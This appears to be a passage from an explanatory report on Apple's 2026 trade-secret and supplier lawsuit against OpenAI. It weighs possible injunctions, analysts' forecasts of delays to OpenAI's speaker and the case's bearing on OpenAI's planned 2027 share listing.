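OpenAI's hardware business would benefit most from an injunction barring Apple from threatening to withdraw orders from suppliers because they also work for OpenAI. Suppliers would no longer need to hide meetings, and OpenAI could use more factories for its later products. OpenAI might also recover the extra cost of the alleged night shift.

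The order could not make a factory accept OpenAI's work or give OpenAI a production line that Apple had lawfully reserved. A supplier might still choose Apple because it buys more. Davila would have to write the order precisely enough for Apple to know which conversations it prohibited.

If OpenAI proved its claim about Employee X, Davila could order Apple to return the files and to keep anyone who had seen them from working on competing products. On the employment claim, he could bar Apple from enforcing the one-year hiring restriction if he found it unlawful. California courts disagree about such terms, so OpenAI might lose on that point.

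None of this would excuse OpenAI if it had used Apple's secrets. If both companies won damages, the court could subtract one award from the other, but an injunction against OpenAI's product would remain in force.

A win in July would also come too late to help a speaker that launched in March. OpenAI could ask for a preliminary injunction to protect its suppliers before then, but there are no reports that it has. If it did, it would have to explain why it waited until late November to sue over the alleged threats.

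### How much delay analysts expect

Paolo Pescatore, an analyst at PP Foresight, told Reuters that the suit could delay OpenAI's hardware "even if the allegations are not proven" (quoted in Sohail, 2026: *Analyst Calls Apple's And OpenAI's Relationship "Increasingly Fragile"*). Axios' *Litigation could pause OpenAI device plan* (2026) said the case could "derail or slow" the launch. Lowenstein Sandler warned that a broad injunction could also hurt any partners counting on the launch.

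Saurabh Vishnubhakat, a professor of intellectual property law at Cardozo School of Law, expected less damage. He told Forlini and Herrera that the suit would more likely "slow, compartmentalize, and reshape" the project than kill it. OpenAI might have to isolate files or employees, redo engineering work, or replace a supplier. Bloomberg Intelligence predicted that Apple would get "targeted preliminary relief". The October order is close to that forecast, although OpenAI agreed to the order.

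Most of the people who expected no delay were unnamed sources familiar with OpenAI's plans. They know more than outside analysts but may want to reassure investors and recruits. Even Bloomberg's source said the dates could change as OpenAI reviewed Apple's claims.

All these forecasts date from July, before the October order and before OpenAI described its trouble with suppliers. In August, The Next Web's *Apple asks a court to freeze OpenAI out of its trade secrets* (2026) described the suit as disrupting OpenAI's hardware plans but named no missed date or canceled product. Vishnubhakat's view fits the public evidence best. The case has added work and perhaps cost, and no report has shown that it delayed the speaker. The wider family of devices looks more exposed, because OpenAI still has to hire engineers and find factories for it.

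### The share listing

OpenAI announced on 8 June 2026 that it had confidentially submitted the registration statement for an initial public offering (IPO), according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Confidential IPO Filing Joins Race for Largest Public Listing Ever* (2026). Dina (2026) reported in *OpenAI will go public in 2027, or sooner, its CFO says* that the chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, told staff in August that OpenAI would list in 2027, or sooner if growth held up. By November Brockman was saying OpenAI expected to be ready in 2027, according to Kitson's *OpenAI expects to be ready for an IPO in 2027* (2026).

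Apple's suit probably isn't the main reason for that timing. The New York Times had reported in June, before Apple sued, that OpenAI was leaning toward 2027. Axios expected finances and market sentiment to matter more than the lawsuit. Dina also reported that OpenAI's losses were widening and that Anthropic had overtaken it in revenue.

Brockman said that most of OpenAI's revenue comes from business customers, so a late speaker would have little effect on its current income. A delay would do more to weaken the argument that OpenAI can grow by selling devices. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI wants its speaker to feel alive*, suggested that the device could "supercharge the company's prospects" as OpenAI approaches its IPO. Investors who value OpenAI mainly for its business software have less reason to worry about Apple's suit.

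OpenAI will have to make its registration statement public at least 15 days before it begins presenting the shares to investors. American securities rules require the statement to disclose material lawsuits and the main risks to the company's business. If OpenAI played down a serious risk, shareholders could sue, but if it warned that it might have to redesign a product, Apple's lawyers could try to use the warning at trial.

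A listing before 19 July would expose new shareholders to the verdict. OpenAI could wait until after the trial to list, but posttrial motions and appeals could extend the case well past 2027. A settlement would remove the uncertainty sooner.
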